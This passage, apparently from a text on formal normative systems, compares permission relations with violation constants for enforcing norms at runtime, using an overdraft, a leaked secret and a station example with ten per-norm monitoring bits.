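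The approaches also differ in how they enforce norms while a system runs. With a permission relation, a program can check whether the proposed event is permitted in the current world and refuse it beforehand if it is not. With violation constants, the program has to predict the event's result or wait to see it. Waiting is enough for an overdraft, which the bank can reverse, but not for a message that reveals a secret. Constants are better for recording a breach. In the station example, a monitoring program needs only one bit per norm to record whether the norm is active, and it updates that bit after every trigger or repair action. It does not have to store the 2,048 copies, because the ten bits and the traveller's location identify the current one.
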